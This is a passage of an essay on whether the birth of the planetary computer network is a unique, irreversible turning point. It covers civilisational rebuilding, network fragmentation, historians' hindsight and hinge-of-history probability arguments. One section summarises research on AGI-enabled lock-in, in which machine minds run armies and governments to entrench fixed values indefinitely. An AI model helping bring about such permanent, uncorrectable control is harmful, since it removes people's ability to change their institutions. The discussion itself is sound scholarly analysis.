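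Rebuilding would be slow even with a library. The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials, with a modern society to help him, and the toaster ran for thirty seconds. Kelly told this story in a 2014 talk to show that technologies depend on one another, since a smith needs a hammer to make a saw and a carpenter needs a saw to make a hammer. This supports Hoyle better than anything in Kelly's original essay. But there is an objection. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* compares easy resources to low-hanging apples, and one of its readers points out that losing those apples matters only until people have rebuilt their ladders.

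Hoyle was also talking about other species, which would need millions of years to evolve. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50%, if humans died out but most other mammals survived. Over millions of years, erosion uncovers buried coal seams and new fuel deposits form. Hoyle's argument is therefore strongest for people living within a few thousand years of a collapse. It suggests that they would be slow to build a second planetary computer and might never succeed, but it doesn't show that they couldn't.

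### How anyone knows this is the first

Kelly assumes that nobody wired the earth before us. In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) ask how we would know if an industrial civilisation had existed millions of years ago. They named the idea after intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*.

"The Silurian Hypothesis" concludes that we would be unlikely to find any object or fossil from a civilisation more than about 4 million years old. Cities cover less than 1% of the earth's surface, and the oldest large surface still exposed, in the Negev desert, is about 1.8 million years old. Only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaur skeletons survive from all the dinosaurs that ever lived.

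Chemical traces would last longer, but they would be thin. Industry is about 300 years old, and mud on the deep seabed builds up by at most a few centimetres every thousand years. Schmidt and Frank expect our age to leave a layer a few centimetres thick, while *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts all our pollution within one centimetre. The layer would record a sudden warming, a change in the ocean's carbon, a rise in metals and many extinctions.

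Layers rather like this already exist. About 56 million years ago a great deal of carbon entered the air and oceans, perhaps in less than 5,000 years, and temperatures rose by 5 to 7°C. Almost all the chemical changes found from that event are in the same direction as ours and of similar size. Volcanic activity is a likely cause. Plastics might be a clearer sign of industry, but nobody knows how long they last in sediment. Plutonium-244 would be clearer still, because its only known natural source is exploding stars and its half-life is 80.8 million years. About 62% of any that fell 56 million years ago would still be there, though a civilisation would probably have needed a nuclear war to leave enough of it to detect.

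Schmidt and Frank strongly doubt that any such civilisation existed, and they warn that people could invent one to explain almost any oddity in the rocks. Hoyle's argument gives a further reason for doubt. If industrial species use up the easy coal, the seams that lay near the surface in 1700 suggest that no such species had been at work recently. This is weaker evidence about the distant past, when many of those seams were deep underground. Nobody has found an ancient satellite either, though a predecessor with a network like ours might have put some in high orbits, where there is almost no air to slow them and they could remain for millions of years.

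### What it would take to undo it

On 28 April 2025 the power failed across Spain and Portugal. Phone masts ran on batteries for a few hours and then began to shut down, so by evening people in Lisbon would have struggled to open a street map on their phones. Most people had power again by the next morning, and the phone network came back with it. Engineers can usually repair a local failure because everything outside the affected area still works.

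To end the whole system, something would have to stop people everywhere from repairing and replacing its parts for years. Companies typically replace servers after about five years, and engineers design undersea cables to last about 25. If chip factories closed permanently, the network would shrink over a decade or two even if every power station kept running. The world has few chip factories, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. A war or a severe solar storm could do enormous damage to this supply chain, but it would end the system only if the damage lasted and nobody could work around it.

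People now depend on the network so heavily that they are unlikely to give it up by choice, but an accident could still reverse its emergence. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Dependence makes accidents worse. For example, electricity companies use communications to restart a failed grid, and communications need electricity.

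### One network or several

All this assumes there is one system to lose. Antikythera calls the rival regional systems "hemispherical stacks" and treats the division of computing among them as largely the same process as the division of power among states. If that is right, the network will probably split further whenever relations between the great powers get worse.

Some governments already tightly restrict access to the global internet. China blocks Google, Facebook and Wikipedia. North Korea limits most of its few computer users to a domestic network. During protests in November 2019, Iran cut almost all its internet connections to the outside world for about a week, while many domestic services, including banks, kept working.

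The Iranian case shows that part of the network can disconnect and still function. This makes it less likely that everything would fail at once, but it also makes Kelly's "single thing" a less accurate description. If the blocs separated completely and reconnected fifty years later, a planetary network would have formed twice, even though people had never lost the ability to make computers. This is perhaps the easiest way for Kelly's event to recur, and Hoyle's argument does not apply to it.

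### From railway gauges to machine-run governments

Even a network that broke up could leave permanent effects, through what economists and philosophers call lock-in. Technical standards are the simplest case. George Stephenson built his railways with the rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a width he took from colliery lines. Other companies copied him so that their trains could run on his tracks, and most of the world's railways now use that gauge. Such a standard lasts because changing it is expensive, so a government willing to pay can change it, as Sweden did in September 1967 when it moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right.

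Values are harder to make permanent, although rulers have tried. MacAskill describes how a crusade that began in 1209 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. But destroying a rival sect didn't preserve the Church's authority, which the Reformation broke less than two centuries later.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman write that past governments failed to last because enemies invaded them, leaders died, new technologies favoured new values, and soldiers or subjects rebelled. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could remove each of these causes.

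In their account, a government would first store its values in a machine mind that, unlike a written constitution, could judge new cases. It would keep copies in many places and correct errors by majority vote. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of getting a particular digit wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 100 million. The government would then hand over its army, police and administration to machines with the same values, so it would no longer need human supporters who might change sides. Whenever it suspected these machines had drifted, it could restart the original mind and ask for its judgement.

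Finnveden and his co-authors think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers backed it. They argue that this is feasible but say much less about how likely it is.

MacAskill thinks lock-in could begin modestly. A government secure for ten years might use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, then for forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This requires the risk of losing power to fall very fast. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, and each period is twice as long as the last. Its yearly risk keeps falling, but it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, about 10,000 years, and it will eventually lose power. If its risk per period also halves each time, it has about an 81% chance of never losing power.

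The obvious objection is that nothing in politics has ever lasted like this. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles, and that a world with fewer new inventions and no rival powers would have fewer sources of change. This explains why political instability might end, but it is weak evidence that it will. Removing one source of change may also add less stability than one would expect. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer if people didn't age.

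A commenter on *Irrecoverable collapse* objects that lock-in depends on debatable assumptions about how people will build AGI, and would not apply to a machine copied from a human brain. Finnveden and his co-authors consider such copies, and a government could store and restart one like any other program. But they admit that a mind that learns as humans do might change its values in the process, and that they can't rule out every source of drift. Holden Karnofsky, who has used lock-in to argue that this century is important, calls his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*.

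The split into rival networks also makes worldwide lock-in harder. MacAskill answers that one country could lock in its own institutions and later come to dominate, or that rivals could bind each other through machine-enforced treaties. Both are possible, but each adds a condition to an argument that already has many.

Whether any of this helps Kelly depends partly on the definition of lock-in. *What is lock-in?* collects several, including one that counts a feature as locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. Finnveden and his co-authors instead define a lock-in event as one that greatly narrows what could happen later. By their definition, the birth of the network could be a lock-in event even if the network itself disappeared. But the decisive step in their argument is creating machines that can run a government without people, and wiring the planet only helps make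 that possible. If they are right, the irreversible event comes after the one Kelly announced.

### Whether anything later could be larger

Settlement beyond the earth might have even more lasting effects. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first could keep it indefinitely. The people who divided up the stars would then influence the future far more than the people who built the web.

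A defender of Kelly could credit the network with whatever it makes possible, including spaceflight, but by the same reasoning the steam engine would deserve credit for the network. The claim that the network is unequalled so far is safer, although Smil and Gordon would dispute even that. The claim that nothing will ever equal it would be easiest to defend if humanity died out soon, because there would then be few later developments to compare it with.

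Settlers would also struggle to extend the earth's network. A signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. It takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, far longer than the ten days news took to cross the Atlantic by steamer. Each settled planet would need its own network. Kelly's rule that a planet makes its first connection only once would still hold for each planet, but the event would happen many times in human history. There is also no reason to expect the earth's network to remain the largest.

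## Whether people living through a turning point can recognise it

Kelly's claim about the network is partly a prediction about how historians will see it three thousand years from now. He also wrote that people alive at turning points usually fail to marvel at them. If that is true, he needed a reason to think he was an exception.

### Danto's ideal chronicler

Arthur Danto's *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) develops his remark above about the Thirty Years War into an argument that even perfect attention would not be enough to recognise a turning point. He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, even in other people's minds, and instantly writes it down. On 23 May 1618, Protestant noblemen in Prague threw two Catholic governors and their secretary out of a castle window. The chronicler could record who pushed them, how far they fell and that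 all three lived, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that description depends on the war lasting until 1648.

Danto called such a statement a narrative sentence, one that describes an event by referring to a later one. Historians use these sentences constantly. "The author of the *Principia* was born at Christmas 1642" is true, but a chronicler at the time could have recorded only the birth of a baby in Lincolnshire. An event's significance depends on what follows it, so nobody can state it from knowledge of the present alone. According to *Danto's Dialectic*, his broader criticism was of anyone who claims to know the meaning of history as a whole.

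*What did Danto show?* separates two reasons the chronicler can fail to recognise a turning point. The outcome may still be open, as it was in 1618, when a settlement could have ended the revolt within months. Or the chronicler may lack the necessary concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in Cwm Idwal, a valley in north Wales. Neither noticed the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left all around them. By 1842 Darwin had learned what glaciers do, and he wrote in a paper that a burnt-down house could not tell its story more plainly than the same valley did.

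*What did Danto show?* concludes that the argument has little practical importance, since everyone already knows that open questions have to wait and that ideas change. That seems right for historians, who can wait, but it is less comforting for anyone who wants to know now whether Kelly is right. Nobody knows yet whether the network will last, and deciding whether it amounts to a mind may require a concept that doesn't exist yet.

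The argument affects some senses of *one-time* more than others. People can recognise a first occurrence immediately. The engineers who completed the round-the-world telegraph circuit in 1902 knew that nobody had done it before. But no one can know that an event is unequalled until there are no more events to compare it with. Calling an event irreversible is also a claim about the future, though people sometimes know enough about how the world works to make it with confidence. A biologist who sees the last pair of a species die can say immediately that the loss is permanent.

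Danto also rules out only certainty, and a good guess can still be useful. In August 1619, while the German electors were meeting in Frankfurt, one observer reportedly warned that if the Bohemians deposed their king, everyone should prepare for a war of twenty, thirty or forty years. He could not have known how long the war would last, but he expected a long one because he thought Spain and Austria would spend all they had to recover Bohemia.

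The Thirty Years' War got its name soon after it ended. Parker, in *Reading History*, found that an English newspaper began a series on "the late Thirty Years' War in Germany" in February 1649, within months of the peace. But even in hindsight, people did not agree on what the war was. The Dutch saw the German fighting as part of their own eighty-year revolt against Spain, and France and Spain fought on until 1659. Sutherland (1992), in *The Origins of the Thirty Years War*, calls the war "a largely factitious conception" that has become an indestructible myth.

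### Two million diplomatic cables

Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, tested how well people can guess, as events happen, what historians will care about. They used 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official published record of American diplomacy.

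The researchers had no direct record of how important the diplomats thought each cable was, so they inferred it from the cables' labels. A cable might be marked secret, urgent or "Cherokee", which meant it needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. Historians on the team gave each of 22 such labels a weight, then scored each cable by adding up the weights of its labels.

They also built a stand-in for Danto's chronicler. This was a computer model that used the labels and the full text of the cables from 1973 to 1978 to find out what kinds of cable historians had later chosen. The team then tested it on the cables from 1979. There were 321,654 of them, and historians had chosen 168, which is 0.05%, or about one in 1,900. The last three rows below follow from the researchers' counts:

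| 1979 cables | Diplomats' labels | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as important | 770 | 200 |
| Flagged, and historians chose them | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged, but historians did not choose them | 753 | 173 |
| Historians chose them, but not flagged | 151 | 141 |
| Precision (share of flagged cables that historians chose) | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall (share of chosen cables that were flagged) | 10% | 16% |
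| Precision compared with picking at random | 42 times better | 258 times better |

Of the 770 cables that the diplomats' labels singled out, historians later chose 17. A random selection of 770 would probably have included none, so the diplomats' judgement had some value. But there were 44 false alarms for each success, and the diplomats missed nine out of ten of the cables that historians later chose.

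Both things can be true because the important cables were so rare. The researchers also tried easier versions of the task, using cables from all seven years, and scored the labels on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The labels scored 0.86 with one unchosen cable for each chosen one, 0.33 with fifty, and 0.05 with the full set.

The diplomats' worst false alarms were nearly always secret and often urgent, such as reports of delicate contacts with foreign leaders. The diplomats had confused what needed attention that day with what would matter later. The model did better partly because it used information about each cable's subject. One cable from Baghdad reported that Saddam Hussein was firmly in charge. The diplomats had not marked it urgent, but the model ranked it in the top 0.03% of all cables.

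The model was much worse at identifying something unfamiliar. Historians chose one short cable about the department's policy of not hiring gay people, which the department had treated as routine administration. The model gave it the second-lowest score of any chosen cable, and nothing else like it appears in the official volumes for those years. Later historians came to see gay rights as a subject with a history, much as Darwin came to see the glacier, and this is partly why the cable became historic.

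Only three of the chosen cables were on both lists. Someone who checked every cable flagged by either the labels or the model would still have found only 41 of the 168.

It is hard to say whether an ideal chronicler would do better or worse than the model. He would know a great deal that never got into a cable, but he would not have the choices historians made decades after 1979, which the model's training relied on.

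The official selection is also an imperfect standard. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) quotes the sociologist Emily Erikson, who points out that the selection depended on the judgement of a few historians. They were looking for documents about American foreign policy, and a historian of Iran or of computing would have chosen others. They also had no reason to print every cable about the same negotiation. Risi and colleagues found that 83 of the model's 173 false alarms concerned the same subjects as its successes. If we count those 83 as successes, the model's precision rises to 55%, but it still misses the same 141 cables.

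The larger limit is that judging a cable is a different task from judging an era. A diplomat in 1979 was judging one message among hundreds of thousands, usually within a day. Someone who asks which inventions of the late twentieth century will matter has perhaps a few dozen serious candidates and can watch them for years. The result with fifty unchosen cables for each chosen one suggests that contemporaries would judge inventions more accurately than cables, though far from perfectly. But historians judged the cables after only a few decades, while Kelly was predicting a judgement three thousand years away, which later events have far more time to change.

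### The economists and the internet sceptics

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in March 1776. In the same week, one of James Watt's first commercial steam engines began pumping water from a Staffordshire colliery. Smith knew Watt, who had made instruments for the University of Glasgow while Smith taught there. Yet E. A. Wrigley, the historian whose coal figures appear above, has pointed out that Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo did not expect what we call the Industrial Revolution. They thought growth would end in a stationary state.

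The classical economists had good reasons to expect a limit on growth. Food, wool, timber and leather all came from the land, and there was only so much land. As the population grew, farmers would have to plough poorer soil, food would cost more, profits would fall, and people would stop investing. Ricardo was still arguing this in 1817. The argument fails if an economy can get its energy from underground, as England was already doing. The economists knew about coal, and Smith wrote about its price, but they had no theory in which it could lift the limit on growth.

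Other people recognised the change sooner than economic historians usually do. In 1837 the French economist Adolphe Blanqui wrote of an industrial revolution, and in 1845 Friedrich Engels wrote that its importance was "only now beginning to be recognised". Engels was writing 69 years after Watt's engine started work at a colliery, longer than the time that has passed since the ARPANET's first link.

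People also missed the importance of the internet, and for his anniversary essay Kelly spent weeks reading old magazines to find examples. In 1989 Stephen Weiswasser, an executive at the television network ABC, told him that the internet would be "the CB radio of the '90s". *Time* explained in late 1994 that it was not designed for commerce and was awkward for newcomers. In February 1995 the astronomer Cliff Stoll dismissed online shopping in *Newsweek* as "baloney". (Stoll later opened an online shop that sold handmade glass bottles.)

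This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kelly went looking for bad predictions, which any large archive has plenty of, and Stoll's article is famous because it was wrong. To know how often contemporaries miss an important technology, we would also need to count the people who got it right and those who just as confidently dismissed technologies that did fail.

Kelly is fairer when he admits that he and his colleagues also misjudged the network. Before 1995, *Wired* took it very seriously but expected it to become something like television with 5,000 channels. The public made the opposite mistake. In a survey from about that time, a few hundred people said they would pay for courses, reference books and electronic voting, and ranked games and dating near the bottom. Ten years later, according to a study Kelly cites, playing games was the most common online activity. Many people had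 recognised that something important was happening without knowing what it was.

Some of the verdicts in Kelly's essay also look different today. As an example of needless alarm, he quoted Jeff Johnson, who worried in 1995 that large corporations would control the information highway within ten years. That worry looks more reasonable now that a few companies run most of the world's searches and social networks. Kelly also cited a 2004 survey in which two-thirds of the professionals questioned expected networked devices to allow more surveillance by governments and businesses. He called this a safe bet that missed the real story, but their expectation has held up better than his own prediction of an immune system for the whole network.

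### Bacon, Li Si and Henry Adams

Francis Bacon is probably the best example of someone who recognised a turning point. In *Novum Organum* (1620) he wrote that printing, gunpowder and the compass had changed the whole world, and that no empire, sect or star had influenced human affairs more. Few historians would disagree, but he was describing inventions that were already old. Europeans had by then been printing with movable type for about 170 years, using gunpowder weapons for about 300, and steering by the compass for more than 400.

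He could also explain how each invention had its effect, through learning, war or navigation. That makes his judgement more impressive than a lucky guess, particularly about printing, which had no visible effect on English productivity in its first century.

Francis Bacon believed that a great renewal of knowledge had begun in his own time. He was right that natural knowledge was about to change, and historians now place him in the middle of the Scientific Revolution. Yet he rejected Copernicus's theory that the earth moves, which was one of the main changes already under way.

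Li Si, a minister in the Chinese state of Qin, is harder to classify. He urged his king to conquer the rival states immediately because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages", and warned that if the king waited, nobody would ever be able to do it. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes this as an example of people overestimating the importance of their own time, and argues that our poor record of such judgements is a reason to doubt that we live at the most influential time.

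Li Si was right that unification mattered. The king of Qin defeated his last rival in 221 BCE, became the First Emperor, and imposed one script and one set of measures. Emperors ruled China, with interruptions, until 1912. But Li Si was wrong that there would be only one chance to unify it. The Qin dynasty collapsed after about fifteen years, and within a few years the founder of the Han dynasty had put most of the empire back together. Li Si was also trying to start a war, which gave him a reason to exaggerate.

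In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, written in 1909, the American historian Henry Adams predicted that human thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. He proposed that the length of each phase of thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. He gave the mechanical phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electric phase would last about 17 years, until 1917, and the next about four. The prediction was wrong, as physicists developed quantum mechanics in 1925.

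Adams allowed that the mechanical phase might last another hundred years. A mechanical phase of 400 years would be followed by one phase of 20 years and another of about four and a half, which puts the end at about 2025. That date has now passed too. Kelly said that Kurzweil's chart puts the climax close to the time it is drawn up, and the same is true of Adams's rule.

Adams made better predictions when he avoided dates. In 1862, during the American Civil War, he wrote to his brother that science might one day have the existence of mankind in its power, and that the human race might "commit suicide by blowing up the world". He reasoned from how fast weapons were improving rather than from a law of history.

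### Goethe at Valmy

On 20 September 1792, a French revolutionary army held off the Prussians near the village of Valmy in a battle fought mostly with cannon. Johann Wolfgang von Goethe was with the Prussians. By his own account, he told the officers that evening that a new epoch in world history began from that place and that day, and that they could say they had been there.

Goethe published the story only in 1822, which weakens it as evidence that he recognised the turning point while living through it. By then he knew that France had abolished its monarchy the day after the battle, and that Napoleon had conquered much of Europe and then lost. He may have said something of the kind at the time. In a letter written a week after the battle, he was glad to have seen the events with his own eyes and called the time an important epoch. But calling it an important epoch is a much weaker claim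 than calling it a new epoch in world history, and thirty years of hindsight could explain the difference.

Kelly repeats a similar story about the birth of the web. Eric Schmidt, later the head of Google, remarked that there was nothing about the web the day before the Netscape flotation and everything the day after. But the articles Kelly found in *Time* and *Newsweek* had appeared months earlier. He went back to the magazines because, he admits, an early enthusiast's memories can be unreliable.

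Researchers can make the same mistake. Risi and colleagues list the discovery of the structure of DNA among events that people immediately hailed as historic and still do. But the historian Robert Olby found that its reception in the 1950s was quiet, and that its fame grew as later work showed how much it explained. Measuring how often people judge the events of their own time correctly requires records written at the time, because successful predictions are easy to remember and easy to embellish later.

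### The Anthropocene vote

Geologists recently had to decide formally whether a new epoch in the earth's history has begun in their own time. At the start of this century, the chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that human activity had ended the Holocene, the epoch that began 11,700 years ago after the last glaciation. A working group formed in 2009 to study the idea. In October 2023 it proposed a new epoch, the Anthropocene, beginning in about 1950, according to *The Anthropocene*, an account by the International Union of Geological Sciences.

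A new unit of geological time needs a reference point, a level in one body of rock or sediment that marks the start of the unit worldwide. The working group chose mud from the bottom of Crawford Lake in Ontario, where plutonium from nuclear tests appears in the early 1950s. The proposal also had to win at least 60% of the votes in a subcommission of specialists, as the Institut Botànic de Barcelona (2024) reports, before two higher bodies could consider it.

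According to IUGS, the subcommission rejected the proposal in March 2024 by 12 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions (early press reports gave 2). IUGS describes three main objections. People had changed the planet long before 1950, through farming, the colonisation of the Americas and early industry. Their effects reached different places at different times, so no single date fits. And the proposed epoch was shorter than a human lifetime, whereas other units last thousands or millions of years.

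The last objection applies Danto's argument to geology. Philip Gibbard, a Cambridge geologist with a vote on the subcommission, told Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, that geologists deal with the past, not the future. Renato de Almeida, a geologist at the University of São Paulo, accepted all the proposers' claims about human impact but argued that nobody can know what changes will follow, and that the animals and plants of the Holocene are still here.

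The end of the Cretaceous period shows why a turning point is hard to recognise at the time. Berliner Zeitung's *Das Menschenzeitalter* explains that the period ended 66 million years ago and that its reference point is a layer rich in the metal iridium. Most geologists think an asteroid left this layer. A geologist alive the following year would have known that something terrible had happened, but could not have known that mammals would replace the dinosaurs as the largest land animals, which is much of why the boundary matters to us.

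Gibbard and some colleagues would rather call the Anthropocene an event, a looser term that needs no single starting date and no vote. Geologists already use the term for the Great Oxygenation, when oxygen built up in the air over about 300 million years. Calling the Anthropocene an event would let geologists recognise the change now and decide its rank later.

The subcommission's chair, Jan Zalasiewicz, and a vice-chair, Martin Head, who were on the losing side, said that the discussion had been too short and that new evidence had been left out. Head also told Eos that the vote had broken the organisation's statutes. In 2026, according to Alto Adige's *Braccio di ferro sull'Antropocene, la bocciatura fu irregolare*, Georg Schäfer and colleagues at a Max Planck institute in Jena argued that most of the votes were invalid under the rules and that nobody had published a proper scientific justification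 for the decision. IUGS maintains that the vote followed the rules, and 15 of the 17 subcommission chairs in the parent body agreed that it was valid.

These complaints bear on whether the decision was fair, but they don't answer Almeida. Stockholm University's *The case for the Anthropocene Epoch is stronger* (2025) reports a better reply from Alasdair Skelton and Kevin Noone, who argue that the same criteria would also disqualify the Holocene. The Holocene is short by geological standards and only the latest of many warm intervals between glaciations. It probably counts as an epoch because we live in it. If so, geologists have already let the importance of the present influence their timescale once, though this could equally be a reason not to do it again.

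In *The Anthropocene was rejected as a geological epoch*, Zalasiewicz, Waters and Head (2026) cite over a hundred lines of evidence from 12 sites that the earth changed as a connected system in the mid-twentieth century. They say the subcommission never disputed this evidence, only whether seven decades are enough for an epoch. The two sides are therefore closer than the vote suggests, since they agree about what has happened so far but not about whether anyone can rank it yet.

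### When recognition is feasible

Half of the common form of plutonium in the Crawford Lake mud decays every 24,000 years or so, which means about 6% will remain after 100,000 years. People can therefore know today that the layer will long outlast them, but not whether it will mark the beginning of an epoch or just be a thin, unusual layer within a much longer Holocene.

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous amounts of energy. He understood the process well enough to foresee bombs, and he later gave his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He could see that such a weapon would matter before anyone had built one, but nobody could work out from the physics whether governments would use it in one war, in many or in none.

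Szilard, the observer at Frankfurt and Bacon all partly understood how a cause would produce its effects. So did Li Si, but he wrongly added that the chance could never come again. Adams based his dated prediction on a pattern with no underlying mechanism. These cases are too few to prove a rule and were chosen partly with hindsight, but they suggest that people living through a change are better at judging what it can do than how it will rank in history.

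Some claims about the network rest on mechanisms that people understand. Engineers know how it carries messages, and economists can work out how faster news affects prices. But nobody has a tested account of how a planetary network could become a new mind, as Kelly claims it has, or of what would keep it thinking for three thousand years. Without such an account, people living through the birth of that mind would have no reliable way to distinguish it from the growth of a very large communications network.

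## How likely it is that we live at a unique point in history

People who can't tell from the inside whether they live at a turning point can still ask how likely this is before considering any evidence. In *On What Matters* (2011), the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", because the world had never changed so fast and people would soon have even greater powers. He thought that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he suggested that our time may be the most critical part of the history of the universe, since there are probably no other intelligent beings within sight of us.

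MacAskill points out that Parfit hardly argued for the claim, but describes two views that could support it. The first is the Time of Perils, a name MacAskill takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity has been in unusual danger since nuclear weapons gave it the power to destroy itself, and will be until it becomes wiser or spreads to other planets. The view supports the claim only if the danger is temporary. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10% a century forever, humanity would last only about ten more centuries on average, so surviving this one would gain it little.

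The second view is that a technology will soon let whoever controls it lock in their values permanently. MacAskill associates this mainly with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect the technology to be a machine more intelligent than people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that controlling such a machine is "probably the last challenge we will ever face".

### Pivotal, influential and merely new

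To make Parfit's claim testable, MacAskill defines the *influentialness* of a time as how much expected good someone could do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. ("Expected" means that each possible result counts in proportion to its probability.) He chose this definition because he wants to know whether people should give to good causes now or later. Money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so the case for waiting is strong unless today's opportunities are far better than later ones will be.

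A time can be pivotal without being influential. Suppose a hunter-gatherer once had a chance to change the whole future of humanity but no way of knowing it. MacAskill would call that time pivotal but not influential, because nobody then could have used resources to improve the future except by luck. Influence in his sense also doesn't require anything to happen. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do, and could have kept him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if they did nothing.

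An enormous discontinuity can happen at a time when people have little influence over it. The asteroid that ended the Cretaceous changed life on earth permanently, but nobody was there to affect the outcome. The arrival of the planetary computing system could also be a huge break that no one had much power to direct. By the early 1970s, separate teams in the United States, Britain and France were all linking computers. If the Americans had given up, one of the others would probably have built something like the internet.

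### One in a hundred million

MacAskill's main argument against Parfit begins with the self-sampling assumption, the rule that before looking at any evidence, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from everyone who will ever live. For example, if all you know is that you live in Scotland, the chance that you are one of its hundred funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million.

The earth should remain habitable for about another billion years. Even at a billion people a century, 10,000 trillion people would be born in that time, and settling other stars would add vastly more. MacAskill also gives a much more cautious figure of a hundred trillion. On that figure, the chance of being among the million most influential people is a million divided by a hundred trillion, or 1 in 100 million.

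Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by this factor gives its odds after the evidence. Raising the chance from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A good medical trial that just passes the usual test of statistical significance has a factor of about 3. Statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive, but here it would raise the chance only to 1 in a million.

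MacAskill thinks the case for either view falls far short of what is needed. Both views rest on informal arguments about the future, which few outside critics had examined when he wrote.

MacAskill adds that the belief is "fishy" as well as improbable. If someone deals out a well-shuffled pack of cards, the exact order you see had about a 1 in 10⁶⁸ chance of occurring, yet you should still believe what you see. If the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Both orders are equally improbable in a shuffled pack, but only the second has another explanation that makes it likely. Similarly, bad reasoning could explain why we believe we live at the hinge of history. People tend to overrate their own times, and those who want the world to take extinction seriously (MacAskill includes himself) have a further motive to exaggerate.

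MacAskill had quantified this in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a 2019 post that he later developed into the chapter. He assumed that people living at the most influential time would certainly see signs of it. But people at other times would sometimes see such signs too, for example during the lifetime of the Buddha or Muhammad, the Reformation or the world wars. If this happened in just one of the last hundred centuries, the false alarm rate is 1% and the Bayes factor is 100. If it happened in five, the Bayes factor falls to 20.

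In 2019 he put his own probability at between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the range made-up and unstable. The later chapter gives no overall figure, and *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* criticises this omission. The criticism is fair, because a reader could mistake his starting point of 1 in 100 million for his final view.

### A hinge that might be the end

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version of the claim includes the assumption that humanity does survive and goes on to have an astronomical number of descendants. If we knew that his version was true, preventing extinction would not be urgent, since we would already know that it wasn't going to happen soon.

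Mogensen proposes that the claim should say only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. This makes a surprising difference to the prior. Suppose you are on your way to a party. There is a 10% chance that 10 people will be there and a 90% chance that 1,000 will, so the expected number is 901. It's tempting to conclude that your chance of being the funniest person there is 1 in 901. But you have a 1 in 10 chance at the small party and a 1 in 1,000 chance at the large one, which gives

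(0.1 × 1/10) + (0.9 × 1/1,000) = 0.0109

or about 1 in 92. The small party contributes most of the total even though it probably won't happen. In symbols, if *N* is the number of people, the right prior is the expected value of 1/*N*, not 1 divided by the expected value of *N*.

If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the same reasoning gives a chance of at least 1 in 77,000 that we are among the million most influential people alive now or in the future. That is over ten trillion times the figure MacAskill gets by assuming that people will settle the stars.

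One in 77,000 is still a low prior, and raising it to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of about 8,600. Almost all of that probability comes from the case in which we are the last generation, so no later one can be more influential. In a note he added to his post in 2020, MacAskill explained that he was judging the joint claim that this is the most influential century *and* that an enormous future lies ahead. His original argument still applies to anyone who thinks we will probably survive and still be the people who mattered most, as Parfit seems to have thought.

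### A prior that favours early times

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the risk of human extinction, had objected to the 2019 post for a different reason. He thought MacAskill was wrong to give every century the same prior, because extinction and lock-in can each happen only once. Suppose one of these events has a 10% chance of happening in any century if it hasn't happened already. The chance that it happens in the first century is 10%, in the second 9% and in the third 8.1%, and it keeps falling with each later century.

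Nobody knows the risk, so Ord started from a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has not happened in *n* periods, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next one at 1/(*n* + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a chance of 1 in 2,002 for this century. But Ord preferred to count lives rather than years. He estimated that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% on a variant of the rule that he favored.

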